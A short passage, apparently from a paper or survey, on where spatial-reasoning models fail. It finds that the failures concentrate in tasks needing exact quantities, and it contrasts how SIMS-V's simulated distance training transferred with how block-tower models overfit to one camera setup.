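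Many of the failures also involve tasks that require exact quantities, such as counting, aligning views to a fraction of a second and predicting a scene two seconds ahead. Ordering and recognising objects require no measurement. The main exception is SIMS-V, whose training on distances in simulated rooms also helped in real ones, although VSI-Bench gives partial credit for close estimates. SIMS-V's rooms had furniture of familiar size to judge distances by, whereas the block-tower models learned distances that held only for one camera position and block size.
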